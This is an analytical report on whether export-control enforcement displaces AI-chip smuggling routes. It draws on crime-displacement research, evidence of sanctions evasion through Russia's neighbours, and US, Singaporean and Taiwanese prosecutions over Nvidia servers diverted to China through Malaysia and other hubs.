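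Windle and Farrell (2012) extended this reasoning to drugs in *Popping the Balloon Effect*. In the common balloon metaphor, squeezing the drug trade in one place makes it bulge out in another. They argued that the metaphor is too pessimistic because it leaves out partial displacement and the diffusion of benefits. Traffickers who have to move may also end up somewhere less suited to the trade than their first choice.

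Chip smuggling is probably more likely than burglary, but less likely than cocaine trafficking, to move elsewhere when enforcement tightens. Unlike a burglar, a chip broker who quits leaves behind customers who will pay another broker more. A company that has planned a data centre around Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to look for another seller. However, the benefits of enforcement could also plausibly spread beyond the country where it happens. A distributor in Indonesia who reads about a prosecution in Singapore might start checking buyers more carefully, even though Indonesian law has not changed.

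The reviews may also miss some displacement, because a hundred burglaries that move from one district into the rest of a large city are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Chips once diverted through a closed hub could spread just as thinly among many countries.

### Exports to Russia through its neighbours

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and its partners banned the export to Russia of thousands of products, most of which companies could still legally sell elsewhere. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examined whether those goods were now reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move among the four countries with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), by the same researchers, extended the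 work through the end of 2023.

They combined three comparisons: exports before and after the sanctions, exports to Russia or its neighbours against exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods. Suppose European exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rose by 80% while exports of other goods there rose by 50%, and both grew equally fast elsewhere. The extra increase for sanctioned goods would be 20% (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2). Combining the comparisons removes the effects of general causes, such as a boom in the Armenian economy or a worldwide rise in demand for a product.

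Exports from the EU and Britain to Russia fell by more than half. Their exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 20% to 45% compared with other goods. The neighbours' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports. No such differences had been developing before the war.

The new routes took two to four months to appear. The extra exports were visible by April 2022, grew through the summer and then levelled off. If chip smugglers took as long, a closure like the three-month H20 ban could end just as the replacement route opened. But they might be quicker, because many already have front companies in several countries.

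Many of the goods never reached the neighbours. Chupilkin and colleagues found this using mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. The two records had matched closely before the war. In 2022 and again in 2023, more than $2 billion of European exports to the three countries was missing from their import records, about half of the abnormal increase. The missing goods had probably stayed in Russia when they were supposed to pass through it. The gap was about a tenth as large for other neutral neighbours, where officials record goods at the border as they leave Russia or the customs union.

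In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the rule to industrial goods. The extra exports to the three countries then began to shrink, most clearly for dual-use goods, but they did not disappear. The threat of penalties against middlemen was also growing, so the transit rule may not explain the whole decline. Rerouting was weaker for products whose buyers usually rely on bank guarantees or credit. If that holds for servers, a large order on credit would be harder to divert than a small one paid for in cash.

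Even with the missing goods included, the increase in exports to the three countries equalled only about 10% of the direct trade in sanctioned goods that Russia lost, though the replacement rate was much higher for hundreds of individual products. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the transshipments massive because the increase was far too large for local demand. Exports can be very large relative to Kyrgyzstan's normal trade and still replace little of what Germany used to sell to Russia.

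### New suppliers and Hong Kong

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates from annual data through 2024 that the embargo cut the EU's direct exports of listed goods to Russia by 73%, and by about 93% for the goods most useful in weapons. In 2022 Russia lost about $20 billion worth of listed European goods, and higher exports from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea replaced about half of that.

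Ito then tried to separate rerouted European goods from goods that these countries had made themselves. If Kazakhstan was passing on European pumps, for example, its pump exports to Russia should have risen most when its pump imports from the EU rose. But a 1% increase in imports from the EU went with an increase of only 0.02% to 0.03% in exports of the same product to Russia. Ito concluded that Russia had mostly changed suppliers, though the split is uncertain because trade statistics do not distinguish re-exported goods from locally made ones.

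In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, examined Russia's imports of 50 types of product that matter most to its weapons industry. They found that the value of these imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period, and that China's share had risen from 25–30% before the war to at least 75%. China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, in 2025.

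Chinese makers could not replace Western suppliers of processors and controllers or of various other integrated circuits, two important categories of microelectronics. Hong Kong took over most of that trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russia may still be getting mainly chips made in the countries that imposed the controls, now routed through Hong Kong. Their data for Hong Kong are incomplete, and the customs categories do not identify the manufacturer.

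Estimates of how well the controls worked vary with the goods counted and the measure used. In a separate study in French, Emlinger and Lefebvre reported that Russia's imports of dual-use goods grew 40%, from $37.8 billion in 2021 to $52.9 billion in 2023. Their list is much broader than the 50 products that Risinger and Hilgenstock followed. Their figure also measures value rather than quantity, so if prices rose by more than 40%, Russia received a smaller quantity of goods in 2023 than in 2021.

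### What the detour cost

Prices rose, but by very different amounts. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, studied Russian imports in general. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that sanctioned goods had become more expensive even when Russia bought them from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The Bank of Finland published that paper, and its research is also the source of the figures on China in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and on Turkey in Fortune (2025).

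| Goods sold to Russia | Price increase or premium | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All imports, first to second quarter of 2022 | 15.7% | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Strategic goods from suppliers already selling to Russia before 2022 | 122% | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Chinese export-controlled goods, 2021 to 2024 | 87%, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere | The Moscow Times |
| Turkish sanctioned goods | 25% to 55%, compared with other exports | Fortune |
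| Chinese goods among the 50 war-critical types, 2025 | About 300% above what China's other customers paid | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| The same 50 types from all suppliers, most of the war | Less than 50% above the world price | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

The premium Russia paid over China's other customers was smallest for the two product groups that include integrated circuits and communications equipment. For computer-controlled machine tools, it rose from a modest level before the invasion to nearly 300% in 2025, which means Russia paid almost four times as much as other customers. By then, Russia had little alternative to Chinese suppliers. Some of the premium may also reflect better or more specialised goods, because Russia was already paying more than China's other customers in 2021.

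Trade values can be a misleading measure of supply. Fortune reports that the value of Chinese ball bearings exported to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%. The value of trade in AI servers could mislead in the same way, because their prices also change as new models replace old ones.

Most of the extra money seems to have gone to sellers. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that transport and insurance raised prices by 3% and that exporters raised their own prices by an average of 9%. They found that circumvention did not explain the overall price increase, and that many of Russia's new suppliers were cheaper, probably because their goods were of lower quality. In *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, Lefebvre (2026) concludes that the bans did not keep key goods out of Russia but made them more expensive, slower to arrive and possibly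 lower in quality.

A chip buyer has fewer ways than a ball-bearing buyer to save money by accepting lower quality. A Chinese company can buy a Chinese processor instead, but there is no second-rate copy of an Nvidia B200. A closure could therefore produce a larger premium for chips than for ball bearings, up to the limit set by rental prices, and a larger profit for brokers who keep selling chips.

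### Hong Kong and Chinese tariffs

Researchers studied Hong Kong as an entrepôt, a port that imports goods in order to send them on, long before the sanctions on Russia. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of the same trade. More of the trade was missing from the Chinese records for products with higher taxes. A tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with about 3% more evasion.

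Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, found that exporters sent a larger share of a product to China through Hong Kong when the Chinese tariff on it was higher, although the detour gave them no legal tax advantage. They also tested whether transport costs or the skills of Hong Kong traders explained the pattern, and concluded that shipping through Hong Kong made evasion easier.

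These studies support one part of the route-switching model, because traders used the detour more when it could save them more money. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a closure, since Hong Kong stayed open. The traders were also cheating Chinese customs, whereas smuggling AI chips mainly breaks American law. That difference has narrowed since Beijing began restricting imports of Nvidia chips, which gives some buyers a reason to hide them from Chinese officials too.

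### The nearest match for AI hardware

The microelectronics sent to Russia through Hong Kong probably resemble AI hardware most closely of these cases. The trade starts with a lawful sale, the goods are small and valuable, and they pass through a place that handles huge quantities of legal electronics. Russian customs officers have no interest in enforcing Western law. Most importantly, Russian buyers could not easily replace the original manufacturers, so they had to find another route to the same products. They could buy most other goods from Chinese factories instead.

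Network equipment sent to Kazakhstan is another close match, since data centres need it too. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs-union partners, but this product was an exception. Exports of it to those partners grew, mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Exports from the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier before the war, showed no similar increase. A forecaster who expected the old supplier to sell through a new country would have wrongly predicted that the growth would come from the Netherlands.

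The Hong Kong case is only a rough match for AI chip diversion. Russia's arms makers need chips inside missiles and drones, so they cannot rent computing power abroad as an AI company can. Many of the parts they buy are also ordinary and cheap, and a few suitcases of them can supply a production line. A company training a large AI model needs thousands of expensive processors and the servers, power and cooling to run them. Manufacturers can notice such orders more easily, and a delay of several months does more harm because newer chips soon replace the old ones.

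Hong Kong also shows why a forecast for chips would be hard to check. Risinger and Hilgenstock could look for a surge in Kazakhstan's trade in these goods because that trade was normally small. They could not tell whether evasion explained rising exports to Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, because those places import far more of the same goods for lawful reasons. The same problem would arise if diverted servers moved from Malaysia to another country with a fast-growing data-centre industry.

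## Court cases on AI servers sent to China

Unlike trade statistics, court records can identify the company that ordered a diverted server. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least seven cases over the alleged diversion of AI hardware. Most of the details come from indictments and complaints, so they remain accusations until a court tests them or a defendant admits them.

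### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send the servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

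The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had an unnamed company in South-East Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them for the journey to China. The buyer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

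False records named the South-East Asian company as the end user. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the staff saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already left. The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection.

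AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The written plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to November 12, requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. The plea makes the core of the prosecutors' account more credible, but it proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

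On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged to ship the servers to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he allegedly used companies he owned to hide who the orders were for. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

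Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia processors at its sites than it had imported. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) calls the case the most direct link so far between the company and illegal diversion. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The new allegations may not explain the missing processors, because Shao allegedly placed the orders through other companies.

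### The other cases

The Super Micro case is worth more than four times as much as the Singapore and Houston cases combined.

| Case | Alleged goods | Countries involved besides China | Legal status | Reported change under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged with fraud | None |
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Nvidia chips worth millions of dollars | United States, Malaysia, Singapore | Two people charged | None |
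| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips shipped; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | United States, Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged | None |
| Houston, December 2025 | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million | United States | One man and his company pleaded guilty | None |
| Thailand orders, March 2026 | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both unsuccessful | United States, Thailand | Three people charged | A second order after the first failed |
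| Super Micro, March and December 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | United States, Taiwan, South-East Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two fugitives | A new buyer of record |
| Keelung, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | Taiwan | Eight or nine people charged | None |

In the Singapore case, prosecutors accuse the three men of misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singaporean authorities said they might contain Nvidia chips that the United States bans from sale to China, according to the Taipei Times. Because the charge is fraud against the suppliers, prosecutors should not need to prove that the servers reached China.

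The Tampa case involves a company called Janford Realtor, which did no real-estate business. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and used both Malaysia and Thailand. Gerut's account says the only successful shipments took place between October 2024 and January 2025. The group could have moved from one country to the other, but it could equally have used both throughout, as Iran used more than one route at a time to smuggle arms to Yemen.

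Chia's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips from US* reports that police arrested two Chinese nationals in the Los Angeles case in August 2025. EconoTimes reports that the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left. Exporters did not then need a licence for either country. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors there say that people at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand.

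The Keelung case is named after the Taiwanese port city where prosecutors brought it. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that eight people were indicted, including senior managers at the Taiwan branches of international companies. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that nine were charged, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro.

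Taiwanese prosecutors also published a rare estimate of smugglers' profits: more than $21.2 million on the 74 servers that reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). That is about $286,000 a server, nearly twice the margin in the worked example of a smuggler with two routes.

The authorities intercepted the other 56 servers. If the group had already paid for them and could not recover the money, the loss would wipe out its profit at any price above about $379,000 a server. The H100 order that CNAS cites works out at $400,000 per eight-chip server, and the B300 is much newer and more powerful than the H100. The group may therefore have lost money overall, unless its Chinese customers had paid in advance. The 43% interception rate can't be used to estimate the normal risk on this route, because a single investigation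 could have stopped all 56 servers.

### What happened when Super Micro blocked Megaspeed

The clearest sign of displacement in these cases came after Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025 and would no longer sell to it. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that Sun told Liaw Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks, and that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf. Prosecutors also say Liaw wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

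If the allegation is true, the network's first response was to seek a different company to place the order. Shipping to Singapore or Malaysia had not become any harder, and another company in either country would have worked as well if Super Micro had been willing to sell to it. The alleged request does not prove that the Japanese company placed the order or that any servers passed through Japan. If servers had passed through Japan, trade statistics would have shown more of them going there, and an analyst could easily have mistaken a change of buyer for a change of route.

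Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The following month, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. The two men seem to have kept dealing with each other despite both companies' bans.

The $510 million burst of shipments in April and May 2025 began about two months after Super Micro's hold. The network may have ordered more through its existing South-East Asian buyer to make up for losing Megaspeed. There are at least two other possible explanations. The H20 ban had just begun and may have increased demand for smuggled chips. Exporters also expected to have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, so the network may have hurried to ship before then. If so, it was reacting to a closure that never took effect. None of the models of route choice described earlier allows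 for a rush before a closure.

Malaysia is another possible test, but the March 2026 announcement does not name the South-East Asian buyer's country. According to the Taipei Times, Malaysia's trade minister promised closer checks on Nvidia chips in March 2025 after a request from Washington. If the buyer was in Malaysia, the promise did little to slow it down; otherwise, Malaysian officials may have been unable to act against the network.

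Prosecutors do not appear to have described any of these networks as moving because a country tightened its rules. This is only weak evidence against the route-switching model, because few of the countries in these cases had tightened their rules much before November 2026, so smugglers had little reason to leave. A message showing that a broker had left Malaysia for Thailand because of a new permit requirement, for example, would be strong evidence for the model.

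### Routes and willing buyers

In the Thailand case, a scheme failed even though the route was open. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to buy servers for China from a Californian hardware company through a false buyer in Thailand. In October 2023, they ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a company's compliance checks stopped the order. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

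The Super Micro scheme began at about the same time, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). It too used a buyer in South-East Asia and false statements about the end user, but its alleged organisers included a co-founder of the seller and the head of the seller's Taiwan office, who could help get the orders approved internally. Two cases are too few to prove that insiders made the difference. The South-East Asian company may also have seemed a more convincing buyer because it had warehouses that auditors could visit.

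Other cases also involve people on the selling side. Brian Raymond, one of the Tampa defendants, owned and ran a US distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, according to the indictment that Fortune (2025) describes. The Keelung defendants include employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. Many routes depend on the seller's approval, so a corrupt insider weakens that control for every country at once.

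The other recurring role is the intermediary. In the Super Micro case, the servers went from the manufacturer to a buyer in South-East Asia and then to a logistics company, while brokers found customers in China and, allegedly, a financier paid for some of the orders. Because each handles only part of the work, a network of this kind can replace a buyer or a freight company without replacing the rest. This suggests that it could adapt quickly as long as the people who know both the seller and the Chinese customer stay in business.

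An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore, published after the March indictment, argues that Singapore regulates the entry and exit of goods fairly well but has poor visibility into warehouses, where someone can relabel or redirect them. The article is a policy argument rather than an investigation, but it is consistent with the alleged repacking in the Super Micro case. If the article is right, stricter checks at one border would do less to prevent diversion than checks on whether a server is still in the data centre that bought it.

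These cases suggest that finding a company whose orders the seller will accept matters more than the route. But the country limits which companies are believable. An order for 1,000 AI servers is plausible from a firm in Japan or Malaysia, which have many data centres, but would attract attention from a firm in a country with hardly any. Most companies in the destination countries in these cases could also receive advanced chips without a US licence. Smugglers could therefore choose a buyer first and still end up in one of a few countries. As a result, a forecaster who named the largest hub still open might be right about the country even if no smuggler had compared the cost of routes.

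### How the companies and defendants responded

Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process. It said it had blocked Megaspeed from February 2025 and was cooperating with the investigation. US prosecutors have not charged the company. The hold on Megaspeed supports its claim that its controls worked, but Liaw was a board member and senior vice-president, so the alleged scheme reached the top of the company. If true, the charges in Keelung against two more of its staff suggest that the problem extended beyond the three men in the American case.

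Nvidia said in May 2026 that it required strict compliance from its partners and that its own checks had led to prosecutions. It also called diversion "a recipe for failure" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support may deter some buyers, but if the allegations are true, it did not deter those who bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Super Micro servers.

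Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he also said leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" and were hard to control. His explanation fits the long chain of sales in the Super Micro case better than it fits the cases involving a licensed distributor and an Nvidia employee. Huang is not a neutral witness on Megaspeed because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive there.

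The indictment came a few days after his testimony. It does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part, and Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. The company has also delayed a quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it is investigating internally. Liaw's lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment, and it was unclear whether Shao had a lawyer.

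### Which cases reach court

American prosecutors need evidence that connects a crime to US law, and they can arrest people much more easily in California than in Shenzhen. Their cases are therefore not a random sample, and include many US residents, American companies and goods shipped from the United States. A sale of Taiwanese-made servers between two Asian companies would be harder for them to discover and prosecute, even if it broke the same export rules.

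Insiders and false buyers may also be more common in court cases than in the trade as a whole, because schemes that use them leave more evidence for US investigators. Sellers keep orders, audit records and statements about end users, and brokers leave messages on their phones. US investigators can reach more of this material when a scheme needs an insider at an American company than when a Malaysian data centre sells some of its used servers. The Singapore case has a similar bias, because prosecutors who charge people with deceiving a supplier will describe the false statements made to that supplier.

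But court cases, unlike the record of weapons seized on the way to Yemen, include some plans that failed before anything was shipped. US prosecutors could bring the Thailand case even though neither order succeeded, because they charged conspiracy. Failed plans help a forecaster see which obstacles stopped smugglers.

Most investigations also take years, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in export enforcement and spoke to Gerut. The alleged Tampa conspiracy began 26 months before the arrests. The equivalent gap was about 29 months in the Super Micro case and 34 months in the Thailand case. With similar delays, charges over schemes that begin after the November 2026 licence rule would not appear until 2029. Prosecutors can move faster, as they did in the Keelung case, where they brought charges when the B300 had been on sale for little more than a year.

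The number of cases will probably rise regardless of what smugglers do. Gerut reports that Congress has given BIS another $44 million to fight illegal technology exports, and that the administration has asked to double its export-control workforce in fiscal year 2027. Rybicki described anything connected to China as the top priority.

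## Trade statistics before and after countries tightened their rules

Customs offices publish trade figures every month, whereas criminal charges may come years after a server has moved. The figures also cover every declared shipment, including those nobody has investigated. If smugglers left Malaysia when it tightened its rules, Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia should have fallen and its exports to some other country should have risen. The evidence so far gives good reason to think that restricted hardware passed through Malaysia, but it doesn't establish that the traffic later moved elsewhere.

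### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) applies mirror statistics to the server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

In the trade rerouted to Russia, goods appeared in the exporters' records but not in the importers'. Here, China's import records show goods that are missing from Malaysia's export records, as one would expect if smugglers were hiding chips from Malaysian officials. They had less reason to hide them from Chinese officials, who do not enforce American export law, but they may have more now that Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia chips. If buyers start to conceal servers from Chinese customs too, the gap could shrink while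 smuggling continues.

Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same prices and mix of chips, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled chips, most of the estimated total would still have come through other countries or without a matching customs record.

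### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the gap could come from trade through Hong Kong. Export statistics normally list the last destination known when the goods leave, while China's import statistics normally list the country where the goods were made. Suppose a server made in Malaysia goes to a Hong Kong warehouse and later to Shenzhen. If the exporter knew only about the warehouse, Malaysia can record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. According to OEC, a trade-data website, Malaysia exported $985 million worth of computers to Hong Kong in 2022, up by $571 million in a year. Two years at that rate would total almost $2 billion, about 60% of the gap. Trade at that level would explain less than that, because the category also includes laptops and some of the computers stayed in Hong Kong. Shipments through Hong Kong can also be illegal, because US export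 law treats the city as part of China.

Malaysia also assembles servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a newspaper report that the server maker Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month with it. Some servers from Malaysian factories could have reached China lawfully through a third country. Until April 2025, these could have contained Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with US limits.

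The country-of-origin rule is also a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese, unless its papers give a false origin. If the $3.8 billion figure follows this rule, it could leave out some of the diversion it is supposed to show.

Differences in valuation matter much less. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually don't, but these should add only a few per cent to the value of goods as expensive as servers.

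Large gaps also occur in trade unrelated to AI chips. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared US records of imports from China with China's records of exports to the US. The amount missing from the US records has grown greatly since the first trade war began in 2018, with another $25 billion added in 2025. Trade between the United States and Vietnam has a smaller mismatch in the opposite direction.

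A stronger test of the Malaysian gap would use the method economists used for Russia's neighbours. It would check whether the gap appeared only after the US controls began, and whether it was larger for servers than for ordinary computers. If laptops had a similar gap, smuggling would be a poor explanation for the gap in servers.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so Taiwan's export records capture the trade near its start. The best-known figures for Malaysia come from an analyst who posts on X as @kakashiii111 and uses Taiwanese government data. They cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nenni's *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record* reposts the analyst's figures for 2022 and 2023. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives the figures for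 2024 and April 2025, and The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* covers the months between.

| Period | Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia | Average per month | Pressure on the trade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $817 million | $68 million | First US chip controls on China (October) | Nenni |
| 2023 | $1.276 billion | $106 million | Wider US controls (October) | Nenni |
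| 2024 | $4.877 billion | $406 million | – | TrendForce |
| January–March 2025 | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | Arrests in Singapore; US request to Malaysia (March) | The Economist |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | $2.74 billion | US halt to H20 sales | TrendForce |

Exports nearly quadrupled in the year after the October 2023 rules. Tom's Hardware dates an earlier jump in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia to December 2023, two months after the rules came out. That timing would fit displacement, since the new routes to Russia took two to four months to appear.

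It would also fit a boom in data centres. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. Microsoft had announced a $2.2 billion investment there, and the Chinese company Alibaba opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025. Malaysian factories also import chips, put them into servers and export the servers. Taiwan's records don't separate chips for these uses from any that smugglers later divert.

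The surge in early 2025 is harder to link to a particular closure. Singapore's arrests did not change the licence rules in either country, and the servers in that case had gone to Malaysia anyway. In March, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister announced a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). Exports reached almost $2 billion that month and rose again in April. If the request deterred smugglers, lawful growth or other purchases more than made up for it. The H20 ban cannot explain the March increase, because it began in April.

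The growth rate for March also exaggerates the increase, because part of it was a recovery from a weak February. The Economist reports that exports more than tripled from February to March, so they must have been below about $670 million in February. In January they must have been at least roughly $930 million.

### Stockpiling before a deadline

The surge may have come from companies rushing to import before the rules changed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports to Malaysia, and companies expected to have to comply with it from May 15, 2025. They also faced possible US tariffs on the chip industry. Both legitimate data-centre companies and smugglers would have had reason to buy early.

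Stockpiling can look like a successful closure followed by displacement. Suppose a country normally imports $1 billion worth of servers a month. Before a deadline, buyers bring forward half of their purchases for the next four months. Imports rise to $3 billion in the last month before the deadline, then drop to $500 million a month. An analyst who compares the months on either side of the deadline will see a fall of 83%, although buyers have bought the same amount overall as they would have without the deadline. If a neighbouring country happens to open a large data centre at the same time, the analyst may conclude that the trade has moved there.

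Comparing longer periods would reduce this error but not remove it for AI servers, because new data centres and new chip generations also change normal demand within a few months.

### What the customs codes include

Customs officers classify goods by international codes that were not designed for AI hardware. Tom's Hardware explains that Taiwan's trade database groups computer systems under one broad heading, 8471, which covers cheap laptops and tablets as well as Nvidia's most expensive servers. Total value is a poor guide to the number of restricted chips, because a country could import fewer laptops and more AI servers without changing the total.

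The apparent trend also depends on which export category is counted. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while The Economist gives almost $2 billion for GPUs. Exports of computer parts, which may include separate AI chips, were only $61 million that month. They had fallen from $27 million in March 2023 to $15 million in March 2024 while annual GPU exports were growing fast, so the parts figures alone would not have shown that growth.

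A single company can also account for much of a country's trade. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, nearly as much as Taiwan's recorded GPU exports to Malaysia in all of 2024. If a buyer of that size stopped ordering, for lawful or unlawful reasons, Malaysia's figures could fall sharply without any general change in how smugglers use the country.

### Malaysia after the permit rule

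Malaysia introduced its own control on July 14, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that exporters of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit and had to notify the government at least 30 days before shipping. The rule also covers transit and transshipment. It took effect immediately, which left little time to rush shipments out beforehand.

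The permit rule restricts exports rather than imports, so a sudden drop in Taiwan's sales to Malaysia after July would suggest that some of the earlier imports had been bound for another country. The monthly figures above end in April, three months too early to check.

Malaysia's overall trade figures are very weak evidence that smugglers began sending servers to China through neighbouring countries, because they cover all goods. According to the statistics department, DOSM, Malaysia's exports to China and Singapore were lower in December 2025 than a year earlier, while those to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia were higher. This pattern would fit such rerouting, but exports to Singapore fell partly because of petroleum products.

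Individual cases are more informative. On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte commented on reports that some of its servers, containing banned Nvidia chips, had turned up in Shanghai. It said their serial numbers matched machines it had shipped to a company in Malaysia near the end of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). If the report is correct, someone diverted the servers months after the permit rule began. The serial numbers identify the first buyer but not the route the servers took from there.

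Malaysian customs officers also made two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. On June 5, they found 72 servers in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can wait for re-export without formally entering the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the servers were bound for another Asian country and described in documents as computer components. They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The Straits Times headline gives the value in Singapore dollars.

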